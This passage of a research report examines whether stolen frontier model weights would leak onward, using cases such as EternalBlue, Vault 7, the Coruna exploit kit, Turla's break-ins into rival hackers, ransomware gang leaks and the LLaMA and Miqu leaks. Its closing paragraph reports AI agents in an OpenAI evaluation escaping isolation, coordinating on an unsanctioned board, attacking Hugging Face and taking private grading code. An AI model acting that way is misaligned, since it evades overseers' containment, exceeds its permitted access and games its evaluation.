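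The evidence of copying is stronger for an exploit that Itkin and Cohen call Jian. Jian lets an intruder with limited access to a Windows computer take full control. Lockheed Martin's security team caught someone using it and told Microsoft, which fixed the flaw in March 2017 and attributed the exploit to APT31, another Chinese group. In 2021, Itkin and Cohen showed that Jian was a copy of an NSA exploit from 2013.

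Their evidence was details that didn't affect whether the exploit worked. Both programs opened a window named "h", used the same print-job number and contained the same meaningless pair of characters. Jian also had code for Windows 2000, which never had the flaw. That code made sense in the original because the NSA had used the same parts to build a second exploit that did work on Windows 2000. APT31 had apparently copied it without understanding what it was for.

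A timestamp dates the copied part of Jian to October 2014. This date fits the rest of the evidence, though a programmer can fake a timestamp. If it is accurate, APT31 had the exploit for more than two years before anyone outside China caught it, and the public did not learn where it came from for more than six years. Itkin and Cohen suggest that APT31 captured the files during an NSA operation against a Chinese target or on another network that both sides had entered, or stole them from the NSA's own infrastructure.

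No public evidence shows that APT31's copy reached anyone outside China. This fits the idea that a superpower can contain what it steals, but a secret transfer to an ally might also have left no public evidence.

### How the CIA learned of its loss

The CIA took about a year to discover that it had lost many of its own hacking tools in the theft that became known as Vault 7. In the agency's internal review, *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017), the task force judged that in the spring of 2016 an employee took at least 180 gigabytes, and perhaps as much as 34 terabytes, from the network where the agency developed these tools. The task force could not be more exact because nobody had been monitoring users' activity on that network.

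Users also shared administrators' passwords, and the agency had no effective controls on removable drives and did not keep most of its sensitive cyber weapons separate from one another. The task force concluded that the unit had put building weapons ahead of securing its own systems. The CIA had far more money and experience than most of the actors that might steal a frontier model, so its failure is some evidence that skilled attackers can be careless about their own security.

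The agency learned of the theft on 7 March 2017, when WikiLeaks announced that it had the material. The task force wrote that if the thief had given the data to a hostile state and nobody had published it, "we might still be unaware of the loss". Even the review stayed secret until prosecutors used it as evidence in a trial over the stolen tools. Senator Ron Wyden then obtained redacted excerpts from the Justice Department and released them, according to his *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*.

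Vault 7 did not lead to anything on the scale of WannaCry, probably because attackers would have had to rebuild most of the CIA's tools before using them. By October 2017, WikiLeaks had described 35 tools and released user guides, but had chosen to publish only a limited amount of source code. Attackers could use a published weights file without rebuilding the model.

File size may have protected some of the CIA's most valuable material. The agency kept the finished versions of its tools in its "Gold folder". The task force concluded, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks did not have this folder, partly because it was better protected and partly because it took up several terabytes, which made it harder to take. A frontier model's weights are of a similar size. But if the employee did take 34 terabytes, that would be enough for 17 copies of the two-terabyte file that Dean assumed.

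### Tools that people bought and sold

In October 2025 Peter Williams, a former general manager at a US defence contractor, pleaded guilty to stealing eight cyber-exploit components over three years and selling them to a Russian broker. Nextgov's *Treasury sanctions Russian firm* (2026) identifies the employer as L3Harris and the broker as Operation Zero. The contractor intended to sell the software only to the US government and selected allies. The Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* puts the price at up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, an average of at most $500,000 per component. Williams admitted that the thefts cost the company $35 million.

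Operation Zero then resold the tools to at least one unauthorised user, according to the US Treasury statement quoted in MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero*. The Treasury did not name the buyer. This case is the closest of these to the sale of stolen weights that Banerjee imagines, because an insider took the files and a broker in another country bought them, then resold them. The insider also accepted far less than the theft cost the owner. A thief who paid nothing to train a model could likewise afford to sell it cheaply.

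Williams's contracts also promised payments for later support. Exploits must be updated as software changes, so Williams, like Khan, could keep charging the buyer, which a seller of weights probably could not do.

A set of iPhone exploits passed through even more varied hands. In Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026), the company's researchers describe a kit of 23 exploits that could break into iPhones running software from September 2019 to December 2023. They saw three kinds of user in under a year:

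- In February 2025 they captured parts of the kit from a customer of a commercial surveillance company.
- In the summer of 2025 suspected Russian spies hid the same exploits on hacked Ukrainian websites and used them against selected visitors from one area.
- By the end of 2025 criminals operating from China had put the whole kit on a large number of fake finance and cryptocurrency websites, where it attacked vulnerable iPhones wherever their owners were.

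The criminals used the kit to steal from cryptocurrency wallets and to search people's notes for phrases such as "bank account". In at least one case they carelessly used a version meant for testing, which let the researchers read the exploits' internal names. So after the kit reached the criminals, its use became much less selective and its users became easier to catch.

It is unclear how the kit moved between these groups, though Google Threat Intelligence Group suspects an active market in "second hand" exploits. The dates are when its researchers noticed each group, so the transfers could have happened earlier or in a different order.

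The kit was also less effective by then. Apple had fixed one of the main flaws it exploited in January 2024, more than a year before Google first saw the kit, so it worked only on phones with outdated software. As a tool loses value, its holder has less reason to guard it and more reason to sell it while someone will still pay. A thief might likewise guard a stolen model closely while it was ahead of all others, then sell it once better ones appeared. That leak would do less harm, since open-weight models would by then have caught up or come close.

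Another set of iPhone exploits, DarkSword, seems to have spread as Coruna did. In March 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that several surveillance companies and suspected state-backed groups had used it since at least November 2025, against targets in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine. One of the users was the suspected Russian group that had used Coruna.

### LLaMA and Miqu

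Two leaks of actual model weights have had clear consequences, though neither began with a break-in. Meta announced its first LLaMA models on 24 February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week, someone had posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the files over BitTorrent, a system in which users copy files directly from one another. Meta asked some websites to remove material connected with the leak, but by then people had downloaded copies. Within days of the leak, programmers had a version running on an ordinary laptop.

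The other leak involved Mistral. In late January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu on Hugging Face, and people who tried it noticed that its answers closely resembled Mistral's. A few days later Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked an older Mistral model. The leaked copy was compressed and carried a watermark, a hidden mark meant to identify it. The watermark may have helped Mistral recognise its model, but it didn't stop people from downloading it. Others soon converted the compressed file into a form easier to fine-tune.

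In both cases the developer had given the weights to outsiders, and someone with legitimate access leaked them. Mistral's customer is the better comparison with a thief. It had a copy of someone else's model and presumably wanted to keep the developer's trust, but one of its employees still published the model. A thief would not have promised to keep the weights private, but would have more to fear if a leak exposed the theft.

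Neither model was at the frontier, and nobody has traced a major attack to either leak. In July 2023, Meta itself published the weights of LLaMA's successor. A company would guard its best model much more strictly than Meta guarded LLaMA, so the week LLaMA took to leak is a poor guide to how long a frontier model would stay private. The leak does show that weights can reach the public almost immediately once somebody decides to publish them.

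### Where weights would behave differently

Using an exploit tends to expose it, because the hacker has to send it to the victim's computer, where security staff may catch it. Lockheed Martin found Jian this way, and Google obtained Coruna the same way. Someone who uses a stolen model to write fraudulent emails sends the victim only the emails, which look much the same whichever model wrote them. Investigators would therefore find it harder to learn who had the weights, and rivals could not capture the model from an attack, as they sometimes do with each other's exploits.

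Exploits are also much smaller than model weights. Itkin and Cohen point out that moving a cyber weapon between continents can be as easy as sending an email. One of the modules that Coruna's criminal users loaded onto iPhones was about 257 kilobytes, and a two-terabyte weights file is nearly eight million times larger. That size hinders a thief on a monitored network, but not an insider with a portable drive or a buyer and seller who both want the transfer to work.

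A software company can fix the flaw behind an exploit, as Microsoft did before WannaCry, and the exploit no longer works against anyone who installs the fix. No such fix exists for stolen weights. Defenders can repair the flaws a model finds, but whoever holds the weights can use it to find more. The weights lose value only as better models become available or defences in general improve.

The same fact gives the owner of an exploit a strong reason to keep it secret. Each additional user makes it more likely that someone will notice the exploit and fix the flaw, which would make the exploit useless to everyone who has it. If exploits spread anyway, weights might spread more readily, at least among thieves such as fraud gangs, who do not depend on keeping a flaw secret.

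### Whose losses are on record

Most of these chains began when the United States or one of its contractors lost valuable files, which shows that even a superpower can lose them. Only some of the cases bear on whether a weaker thief would lose them again. The Shadow Brokers and WikiLeaks published what they had, and Operation Zero sold what it had. Buckeye may have passed its tools on, and outsiders don't know how Coruna spread. There is no evidence in any of these cases that a rival broke into the first thief's systems and stole the tools again.

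The record supports the idea that stolen files spread, mainly because people choose to sell or publish them. It contains much less evidence about theft from a thief with poor defences, for which break-ins at hacking groups are a better source.

The record also leaves out every thief who kept the stolen files secret. Suppose ten stolen toolkits are known to have spread. That is half of the total if thieves have stolen 20, but only 1 percent if they have stolen 1,000. The public would see the same ten cases either way, so counting them cannot give a leak rate, the chance that a holder loses the files in a given month or year.

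But the record also misses leaks. Jian passed for an original Chinese exploit for four years, and the CIA admitted that it might never have noticed its own loss. A private sale between two intelligence services would probably leave even less evidence. The known cases make thieves look worse at keeping secrets than they are, because successes stay hidden, but they also omit many failures. Outsiders can't tell which effect is larger.

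The times below usually run to the first use that investigators saw, so the later holder may have had the files earlier.

| Files | How the original owner lost them | Later holders | Time | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA exploits, including EternalBlue | Unknown; the Shadow Brokers had them by 2016 | The public, including North Korea and Russia | 28 days from publication to WannaCry; 74 days to NotPetya | Over $1 billion in total; perhaps $10 billion for NotPetya alone |
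| NSA's DoublePulsar backdoor | Unknown; perhaps captured during an NSA attack | Buckeye, then possibly an associated group | In Buckeye's hands over a year before publication | Probably stolen information; no public estimate |
| NSA exploit behind Jian | Unknown; captured in use or stolen from the NSA | APT31 | Copied by about October 2014; caught by March 2017 | Possibly an attack on a US target |
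| CIA's Vault 7 files | An employee took them | WikiLeaks, then the public | About a year from theft to discovery | Exposure of the CIA's methods |
| Eight US exploit components | Peter Williams sold them | Operation Zero, then at least one other user | Thefts over three years; date of resale not public | $35 million loss to the contractor |
| Coruna iPhone kit | Unknown | A surveillance company's customer, suspected Russian spies, criminals in China | About ten months from first sighting to criminal use | Attacks on cryptocurrency wallets; no public total |
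| LLaMA weights | Someone posted them after Meta shared them with researchers | The public | About a week | No major attack traced to the leak |
| Miqu weights | A customer's employee leaked them | The public | Time in the customer's hands not public; Mistral confirmed the leak within days | No major attack traced to the leak |

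## How well do smaller states and criminal groups guard their own secrets?

State hacking groups and criminal gangs often lose files to intruders. Several of these break-ins have been publicly described in some detail, and they are the best available evidence of how well a thief weaker than a superpower would guard stolen weights.

### Spy services that steal from each other

Fourth-party collection means spying on another spy service to take what it has taken. *Walking in your enemy's shadow* (Guerrero-Saade and Raiu, 2017) explains the name by sorting information according to its source. First-party information is gathered by the agency itself, second-party information comes from allied agencies, and third-party information comes from organisations such as telephone companies, which sometimes provide it without knowing. Fourth-party information comes from a foreign service's own hacking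 operations.

A rival intelligence service can steal files from hackers because hackers rarely connect to their victims directly. They rent or hijack servers in other countries, which send commands to the infected computers and collect the stolen files. Many groups pass the files through a chain of these servers to hide where they are going. A rival service with access to the right cables can copy the files as they travel between two servers, or it can break into a server and stay there. Guerrero-Saade and Raiu, then researchers at the security company Kaspersky, describe a backdoor on a server that a spying group called NetTraveler used to store and relay stolen data. NetTraveler's operators already controlled the server and didn't need a backdoor, so someone else had probably installed it.

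Guerrero-Saade and Raiu also argue that being good at attack does not make a group good at defence, and that skilled attackers often monitor their own servers no better than anyone else. Lumen, an American telecoms company whose researchers track hacking groups, says that hackers can't safely use modern security software, because installing it has exposed some groups' secret tools. It adds that they routinely delete logs to hide their tracks, which destroys records that might have helped them detect an intruder.

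### Turla's break-ins in Iran and Pakistan

The best-documented case of an intelligence service using other groups' tools or servers is Turla, a Russian group that the US government attributes to the Federal Security Service (FSB). Microsoft's *Frequent freeloader part I* (2024) concludes that Turla did this to at least six other groups in seven years, some working for states and others criminal.

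The Russian hacking group Turla planted malware on the systems an Iranian hacking group used to run its operations, according to *Turla group exploits Iranian APT to expand coverage of victims* (2019), which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wrote with the NSA's help. Turla copied files, passwords, lists of victims and recordings of what the operators typed, as well as the code it needed to build some of the group's hacking tools. It tried these tools on computers it had already broken into, then used them against new victims. The Iranians almost certainly didn't know. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hackers Exploit Rival Attackers' Infrastructure for Espionage* dates the access to 2017 and identifies the Iranian group as OilRig.

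Even this break-in apparently did not give Turla a full list of the Iranian backdoors, since the group scanned more than 3,500 internet addresses for ones it could take over.

Turla later did much the same to Storm-0156, a spying group based in Pakistan. Lumen found that Turla had broken into 33 of the group's servers, starting in December 2022. One of them was still in contact with Turla's machines almost 22 months later. By the spring of 2023, Turla also seemed to have access to the operators' own computers. Lumen's main evidence for this was an internet address in Pakistan that connected to one of the group's known servers and one of Turla's at the same time on the morning of 4 May. This evidence is circumstantial, but it is hard to think of an innocent explanation.

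Some of Storm-0156's servers held files that it had stolen from Indian military and defence institutions. Microsoft found that Turla also put backdoors on these servers, so Russia could probably read Indian secrets without breaking into the Indian networks. This is the closest public case to a rival service stealing weights from the first thief. Turla managed this kind of second theft at least twice, though the known leaks of American hacking tools include no clear example of one.

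These cases also show a danger for a thief who plans to keep the weights offline. Unless an insider carries the file out on a drive, the thief may have to spend a month or so moving it over the internet. During that time, the file would pass through the kind of everyday servers that Turla broke into, and much of it might sit on them. The thief could encrypt the file first, but Guerrero-Saade and Raiu point out that hackers often keep the key on an automated system, which a rival may also be able to break into.

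### State secrets that reached the public

OilRig lost its files again in 2019, this time in a public leak. In mid-March an unknown person began posting them on hacking forums and Twitter, according to *Behind the Scenes with OilRig*, an analysis by Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks. The files included working backdoors with the software to control them, nearly 13,000 stolen usernames and passwords, and documents that named individual operators. Unit 42 judged that the tools were genuine but could not confirm the names. Nobody has established whether the leaker was an insider, a dissident or a foreign service.

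In June 2025 two hackers copied the files of a man who appeared to work for Kimsuky, a North Korean spying group. *APT Down* (Saber and cyb0rg, 2025), an article in the hacker magazine Phrack, describes data from his workstation and from a server he used to phish for passwords. One of his own passwords was two neighbouring columns of keys on a keyboard. The control page for his attacks asked for a password, but anyone could bypass it by sending a fixed string of text.

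Saber and cyb0rg then published everything, about two months after warning South Korean authorities. The files included source code for the South Korean foreign ministry's email system and thousands of digital certificates that identify South Korean officials. The man had apparently stolen both himself, so one operator's carelessness let anyone download secrets that a single thief had held.

This may not have been a North Korean failure. The man kept office hours on Pyongyang time and used web addresses linked to earlier Kimsuky attacks. But he translated Korean into Chinese and took Chinese public holidays off, and Saber and cyb0rg cautiously conclude that he was Chinese and worked for both countries' interests. DomainTools' *Inside the Kimsuky Leak* (2025) also describes a mixture of North Korean aims and Chinese resources. If he worked for China, the case is evidence of weak security in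 a superpower rather than in a smaller state.

Russia, which steals from other spies so well, has had trouble keeping its own files private:

- A darknet seller advertised internal documents and source-code fragments from SpetsVuzAvtomatika, a research institute that develops hacking tools for Russian intelligence. The institute denied that anyone had breached its network, but Cybernews' *Massive leak links Russian research institute to Kremlin cyber warfare project* quotes researchers who considered the data authentic.
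- Hackers linked to Russia accidentally left thousands of stolen emails on an open server, where British and American researchers found them. Liberal.gr's *Ρώσοι χάκερς υπέκλεψαν 27 λογαριασμούς του ΓΕΕΘΑ*, a Greek account of a Reuters investigation, says that they came from a campaign against at least 284 mailboxes, including 27 at the Greek armed forces' headquarters.
- Hackers claimed to have taken 23 terabytes from the state statistics agency, including data on Russia's losses in Ukraine, according to The Moscow Times' *Cyberattack Hits Rosstat as Hackers Claim Huge Data Theft* (2026). The agency confirmed only an attack on its websites.

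If the last claim is true, the intruders copied more than eleven times as much data as a two-terabyte weights file holds, so size alone would not have protected a model on that network.

Smaller countries can be even slower to notice intruders. Hackers spied on Bulgaria's government undetected from 2021 and took more than 62 million pages of documents over five years, according to Dark Web Informer's *Hackers Steal 62 Million Pages of Bulgarian Government Documents* (2026). Bulgaria is unlikely to steal frontier weights, but the case suggests that a small state might go years without noticing an intruder.

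### Offline machines and locked buildings

Iran has also lost control of equipment it kept off the internet. The machines that controlled the centrifuges at its Natanz enrichment plant had no outside connection, but Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, still reached them, probably on portable drives or contractors' laptops. It changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing the operators normal readings, and by a common estimate it destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Experts widely attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially admitted it.

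Stuxnet, which sabotaged equipment at Natanz, shows that an attacker can get code onto an isolated machine. Stealing a model from one is harder than sabotage, since someone has to carry away a drive or find another way to move terabytes off the machine.

A burglary in Tehran is a better parallel. On the night of 31 January 2018, Israeli agents broke into a warehouse, cut open safes and took much of the archive of Iran's past nuclear weapons work, about 55,000 pages and 183 compact discs. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, revealed the operation that April and said the haul weighed half a tonne. Iran called the documents fakes. Israeli officials later told reporters that the warehouse had no round-the-clock guards because they would have drawn attention to it.

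Anyone who hides stolen weights must choose between an inconspicuous site and a well-guarded one. A plain building with two servers attracts little interest but won't stop a burglar, while soldiers at the door would alert foreign spies that there is something inside. A burglar could carry the model out in a pocket, because the file fits on a portable drive.

Both operations took a great deal of planning by some of the world's best intelligence services, which might be able to steal the weights directly from the developer. Natanz and the archive are therefore better evidence of whether a determined state could get into a vault than of whether a gang or a poor country could.

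### Criminal gangs

Criminal gangs have lost internal files to their enemies, to other criminals and possibly to their own members. Most of the known leaks are of files from ransomware gangs, which typically develop the ransomware and let partners, called affiliates, use it for a share of the ransoms.

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Conti, one of the largest ransomware gangs, threatened to attack anyone who launched a cyberattack against Russia. Within days, someone leaked about a year of its members' chats. According to IAPP's *Russian intelligence-linked ransomware gang has chat logs leaked* (2022), the leaker was believed to be a Ukrainian security researcher who had infiltrated the group. The leaker later published the source code of the ransomware Conti made its money from, and other hackers used it to attack organisations in Russia.

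In February 2025 someone published about 200,000 chat messages from another gang, Black Basta, and said it was because the gang had attacked Russian banks. LockBit's data leaked in May, when visitors to its affiliates' website found a link to the gang's database. The database contained thousands of messages to victims and numerous copies of its ransomware, according to Dataconomy's *LockBit 4.0 panel breach shows internal disorder* (2025). LockBit had stored the passwords of 75 administrators and affiliates as readable text, according to Arete's *LockBit ransomware leak 2025 exposes internal data*. Police had seized much of its infrastructure in early 2024, so it had good reason to be more careful.

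The Gentlemen, a newer gang, is the closest case to a thief with a stolen model. Its members shared AI models from February 2026. In April they passed around an uncensored version of Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, and rented a graphics chip to analyse data, according to a timeline in Ransom-ISAC's *The Gentlemen leak analysis*. Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke…The Gentlemen* (2026) reports that the gang's administrator admitted on 4 May that someone had leaked an internal database. A day later a forum user offered the gang's data for $10,000, and it became public that month.

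The intruder probably got in through 4VPS, a company that rented servers to the gang, according to IT Voice's *When the Ransomware Gang Gets Hacked*. So the gang may have lost its files without making any mistake on its own machines. A gang that ran a stolen frontier model on rented servers would have to trust the server company in the same way, and it couldn't sue the company or ask the police for help.

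Before their own chats leaked, the Gentlemen had used them to discuss how to exploit Black Basta's leak, according to Blizine (2026). Criminals watch for one another's leaks, and leaked weights would interest them much more than old chats.

These leaks exposed mostly messages, passwords and malware. A gang might guard a model worth millions of dollars more carefully. But copies of LockBit's and Conti's own ransomware also leaked, and it was presumably among the most valuable things they had.

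### Superpowers lose secrets as well

One objection is that the United States and China have much the same problem. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor, copied NSA documents (about 1.5 million, by a congressional committee's later estimate) and gave many of them to journalists. Despite that public failure at another agency, the CIA still had not fixed its internal security when it lost its hacking tools in 2016.

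China's record is no better, at least among its contractors. In February 2024 an unknown person posted hundreds of internal files from i-Soon, a Shanghai company that hacked foreign governments for Chinese police and intelligence agencies. The files included chats in which staff complained about low pay. *Newsletter 11 Could Take Forever* describes DomainTools' analysis of leaked internal data on the Great Firewall, China's internet censorship system. Chinese contractors also sometimes deliberately share what they steal. In October 2026 the FBI said that hackers linked to a Chinese company had run a website that gave third parties access to stolen emails (The Hacker News, *FBI Says China-Linked Hackers Ran Portal Giving Third Parties Access*, 2026).

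So the difference between a superpower and a weaker thief is one of degree. It comes from what each can put into guarding a file:

| | Superpower | Russia | Iran or North Korea | Criminal gang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | Many data centres of its own | Some of its own, but few AI chips | Few AI chips; may need machines abroad | Mostly rented or hijacked servers |
| People | Large vetted workforce, with many contractors | Vetted officers, with some work done by outside institutes | Closely watched staff whose families the state can punish | Members who may know each other only by nickname |
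| Counter-intelligence | Large agencies that hunt for spies and intruders | Large and experienced agencies | Harsh at home; Iran's has failed repeatedly against Israel | Almost none, unless a state protects the gang |
| Money | More than enough | Enough to guard one site | Enough to guard one site | Depends on recent ransoms |

Differences in money matter less here than one might expect, because guarding two servers in a locked room costs little. If the FBI is right that North Korea took the $6.3 billion stolen from Binance in October 2026, it could afford a much more elaborate site. The other three rows matter more, and the gang does badly in all of them. It can't run background checks, and it has no agency to warn it if a foreign service recruits its administrator.

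Russia is much closer to a superpower. Its agencies have guarded nuclear weapons designs for more than 75 years, but the leaks above come from contractors, a statistics office and one careless hacking team. If the FSB kept a model in one of its best-protected buildings, it is not clear that China would protect it any better.

### Why a small holder might do better

A superpower has a disadvantage of its own because it would want to use the model widely. To speed up its AI research or arm its military, it would have to give access to many people and sites. A small thief could use the model for one purpose, at one site, with a handful of people.

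The number of people with access to the weights could matter a lot, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a superpower gives 2,000 people access, and each has a 0.1 percent chance per year of leaking the weights. The chance of at least one leak in a year is about 86 percent (1 − 0.999^2000). A group of ten people would face about the same risk if each member had an 18 percent chance per year of leaking them, roughly 180 times the chance for each person at the superpower.

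A superpower would not really let 2,000 people copy the file, and the calculation again treats each person's decision as independent. Still, a thief with less trustworthy people can compensate by giving fewer of them access. This works best for a police state, which can pick ten loyal officers and house them on the site.

The small holder also has no customers, so it doesn't need the website, advertising or servers in several countries that exposed LockBit and The Gentlemen.

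This secrecy limits what the thief can do, and the more it tries to use the model, the more it resembles the groups in the cases above. As at Natanz, each repair or software update at an isolated site also gives someone a chance to bring in a drive.

### How much leakier is a weaker thief?

These cases, like the leaked hacking tools, can't be used to estimate a leak rate, because nobody knows how many groups have kept their files safe. American and British agencies also have little reason to publicise their own fourth-party collection, so Turla's may look more unusual than it is.

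The larger problem is that most of the cases involve everyday equipment. Hackers have to connect their working servers to the internet, and they treat many of them as disposable. A state that stole a frontier model would know that it was unusually valuable. OilRig's lost passwords don't show that Iran would leave weights on a similar server. In the same way, the break-in at an FBI recruitment website that criminals claimed in September 2026 (The Hacker News, *ShinyHunters Claims FBI Breach*, 2026) wouldn't show much about how the FBI protects its informants.

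There is little sign that criminal gangs keep their most valuable secrets on separate, better-protected systems. Outsiders have gained access to the systems that held their chats, passwords and ransomware. A typical gang seems more likely than a superpower to lose control of a stolen model in any given year, probably by a wide margin. Material leaked from gangs also tends to end up in public, where anyone can get it.

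Iran and North Korea probably have a higher leak rate than a superpower too, but the evidence is weaker. There is good evidence about their hacking teams but little about their most closely guarded sites, where the known intruders were among the strongest intelligence services in the world. North Korea might guard a single copy very well. The cases don't establish that Russia's leak rate differs from a superpower's.

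How a state gets and uses the weights may therefore matter more than which state it is. A state could keep the file secure for years if it moved it straight into a guarded room and rarely used it. Leaving the file on its hackers' ordinary servers for even a few weeks would risk a second theft, because Turla and others have repeatedly broken into such machines.

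## Do conditions that favour attackers make containment fail?

Most known thefts from spies and criminals happened before AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own with software tools) could do much of a hacker's work. If AI makes attacks cheap, groups that previously could not have stolen weights from a frontier developer might succeed, and they might guard the weights badly. Every thief, however careful, would also face more attempts to steal its copy.

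### Measuring the balance

Security researchers call conditions offence-biased when breaking into systems is cheaper or easier than defending them. In *Author’s Response to Article Review 83*, Rebecca Slayton (2017) identifies three ways writers measure this: the cost of attack against the cost of defence, the payoff each side gets for its effort, and the advantage of moving first.

Another measure is how quickly attackers exploit a newly disclosed flaw compared with how quickly defenders install the fix. The security company Anomali reported that attackers were using a flaw in GitLab, a platform for software developers, within 48 hours of its disclosure. US government agencies had two weeks to fix a different flaw, in software for managing AI models. An organisation that took two weeks to fix the GitLab flaw would have given attackers at least 12 days to use it.

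Comparing costs alone can be misleading. Slayton, a Cornell University scholar of technology and security, estimates that the Stuxnet attack on Iran's centrifuges cost the attackers hundreds of millions of dollars and Iran only tens of millions. By cost alone, defence had the advantage, but both sides seemed to value Iran's nuclear programme at around $10 billion a year, so these costs were unlikely to deter either side. Slayton's research summary for the Belfer Center, *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, therefore compares the value of attacking, minus its cost, with the value of defending, minus its cost.

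On this measure, stolen weights would be well worth stealing again. Banerjee guessed that a state might pay more than $100 million for a frontier model, and RAND's ceiling for an OC4 operation is $10 million. At that cost, a rival that values the weights at $100 million gains on average from trying to steal the thief's copy if the attempt has more than a 10 percent chance of success. If AI cut the cost to a hypothetical $1 million, the rival would break even at a 1 percent chance. Cheaper attacks therefore threaten containment partly because they make it worthwhile to try, and keep trying, even when each attempt is unlikely to succeed.

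Slayton's main point in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017) is that a balance between attack and defence exists only between particular opponents, not across all of cyberspace. It depends on their skills and technology, especially how well each side manages complicated systems, and on how complicated each side's goal is. Attackers usually have the simpler goal, but Slayton blames most of their successes on badly managed defence.

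The objection matters here because secondary proliferation requires two thefts. Someone has to steal the weights from the developer, and then someone else has to steal them from the thief. AI could make it easy to rob a company with thousands of networked machines while leaving it hard to rob a thief who keeps the weights in one locked room. Stuxnet is a poor guide to either theft because its main expense was learning how the centrifuges worked, which engineers knew but had mostly never written down. A weights thief doesn't need that kind of knowledge to copy a file.

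### What AI changes for each side

Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology collected nine arguments that cyberspace favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, then considered how AI would affect each one (*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, 2025). He concluded that there was no single answer.

Much of the attackers' advantage comes from making more attempts. They need only one success, so a defender who faces more attempts has to stop a larger share of them to stay as safe as before. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of working (another invented figure), 100 attempts have about a 63 percent chance of at least one success. If AI lets the attacker make 1,000 attempts, the defender has to cut each attempt's chance of success to about 0.1 percent to keep the same overall risk.

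A defender with a better model than the attacker's can still lose. Lohn imagines a weak attacking agent that has found 1,000 ways into a system and a strong defending agent that has blocked a million. The attacker succeeds unless the million include all 1,000. Nobody knows whether, in real systems, a stronger agent would find everything a weaker one does.

Defenders have advantages of their own. They decide what connects to what, they can monitor their whole network, and they can run large models on their own machines. An intruder has to use a small model on the victim's computers or send data out and risk detection. Some limits also hold however capable the attacker is. For example, nobody can copy data out of a network faster than its connection allows.

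AI can speed up patching too, but perhaps not installation, the slowest part. Lohn points out that organisations usually take much longer to install a fix than developers take to write it, because updates can require restarts or break other software. Recent events support this. The Associated Press, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (November 2026), described organisations rushing to patch flaws that AI had found. Such haste can itself cause glitches, and the US director of national intelligence attributed an outage at the NSA to this kind of patching.

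Some experts expect defenders to gain the advantage anyway. At the Federation of American Scientists roundtable in July 2025, one participant predicted that AI would let defenders fix flaws at a speed and scale that attackers couldn't match, though people would remain much more vulnerable to deception. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* predicts that attackers will gain in the short term, while slow compliance procedures hold defenders back, but that defenders will gain in the long term.

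Compliance rules would not slow a thief down, but it would also miss much of the long-term benefit to defenders. According to the Irregular Warfare Initiative essay, security companies have an advantage when they can train defensive models on data from their many clients. Lohn notes that defenders also help one another by sharing news of each attack. A group with a stolen model can hardly send its logs to an American security company. Russia could use its own security companies, but a gang would mostly have to defend itself without such help.

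### The attacks of autumn 2026

So far the short-term half of that forecast looks right. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used autonomous AI tools. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, the attackers were finding old weaknesses, such as easily guessed passwords, rather than exploiting new flaws. The NCSC warned that AI can find in minutes weaknesses that might have gone unnoticed for years. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* adds that the attacks had become faster and more persistent at low cost.

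Japan's figures rose even more sharply. The country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). That is about 52 a day, up from fewer than seven. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count doesn't separate them from the rest, and a single break-in at a supplier can produce reports from many of its customers.

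On 13 November, the FBI issued an alert about Artex, an AI tool for testing an organisation's defences that attackers were misusing. According to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*, attackers in some cases went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, and the tool let people with "minimal technical expertise" attack many targets at once. The security company CrowdStrike had earlier said that one Chinese group used Artex to breach about 140 targets in 11 days.

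On 5 December the FBI gave a broader warning that AI-assisted campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement since at least October, according to Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets*. The warning followed intrusions into an unclassified CIA system, an FBI database and systems at the Agriculture Department. US officials increasingly suspected hackers affiliated with China, though no agency had confirmed this and China rejected the accusation.

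These attacks mostly exploited weaknesses that good security would have removed. In the year to August 2026, 88 percent of incidents at large British organisations began in one of four familiar ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. AI agents also often fail. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) describes a campaign against cryptocurrency targets, studied by the security company Check Point, in which agents exchanged 400,791 messages while pursuing 292 objectives. They reported 230 findings but earned the attacker nothing. Some agents mistook a normal server reply for proof that they had stolen the money.

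Ordinary computer systems have become easier to attack, and a thief's working servers are often systems of this kind, though this evidence does not show that a gang could now steal model weights from Anthropic.

The leading laboratories' own models are more capable than the ones most of these attackers used. OpenAI, one of the world's richest AI companies, failed to contain its own agents during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, and they broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how the evaluation was scored. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*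 (November 2026), OpenAI later said that on 19 July five agents had also run commands on its own research computers and retrieved private grading code.

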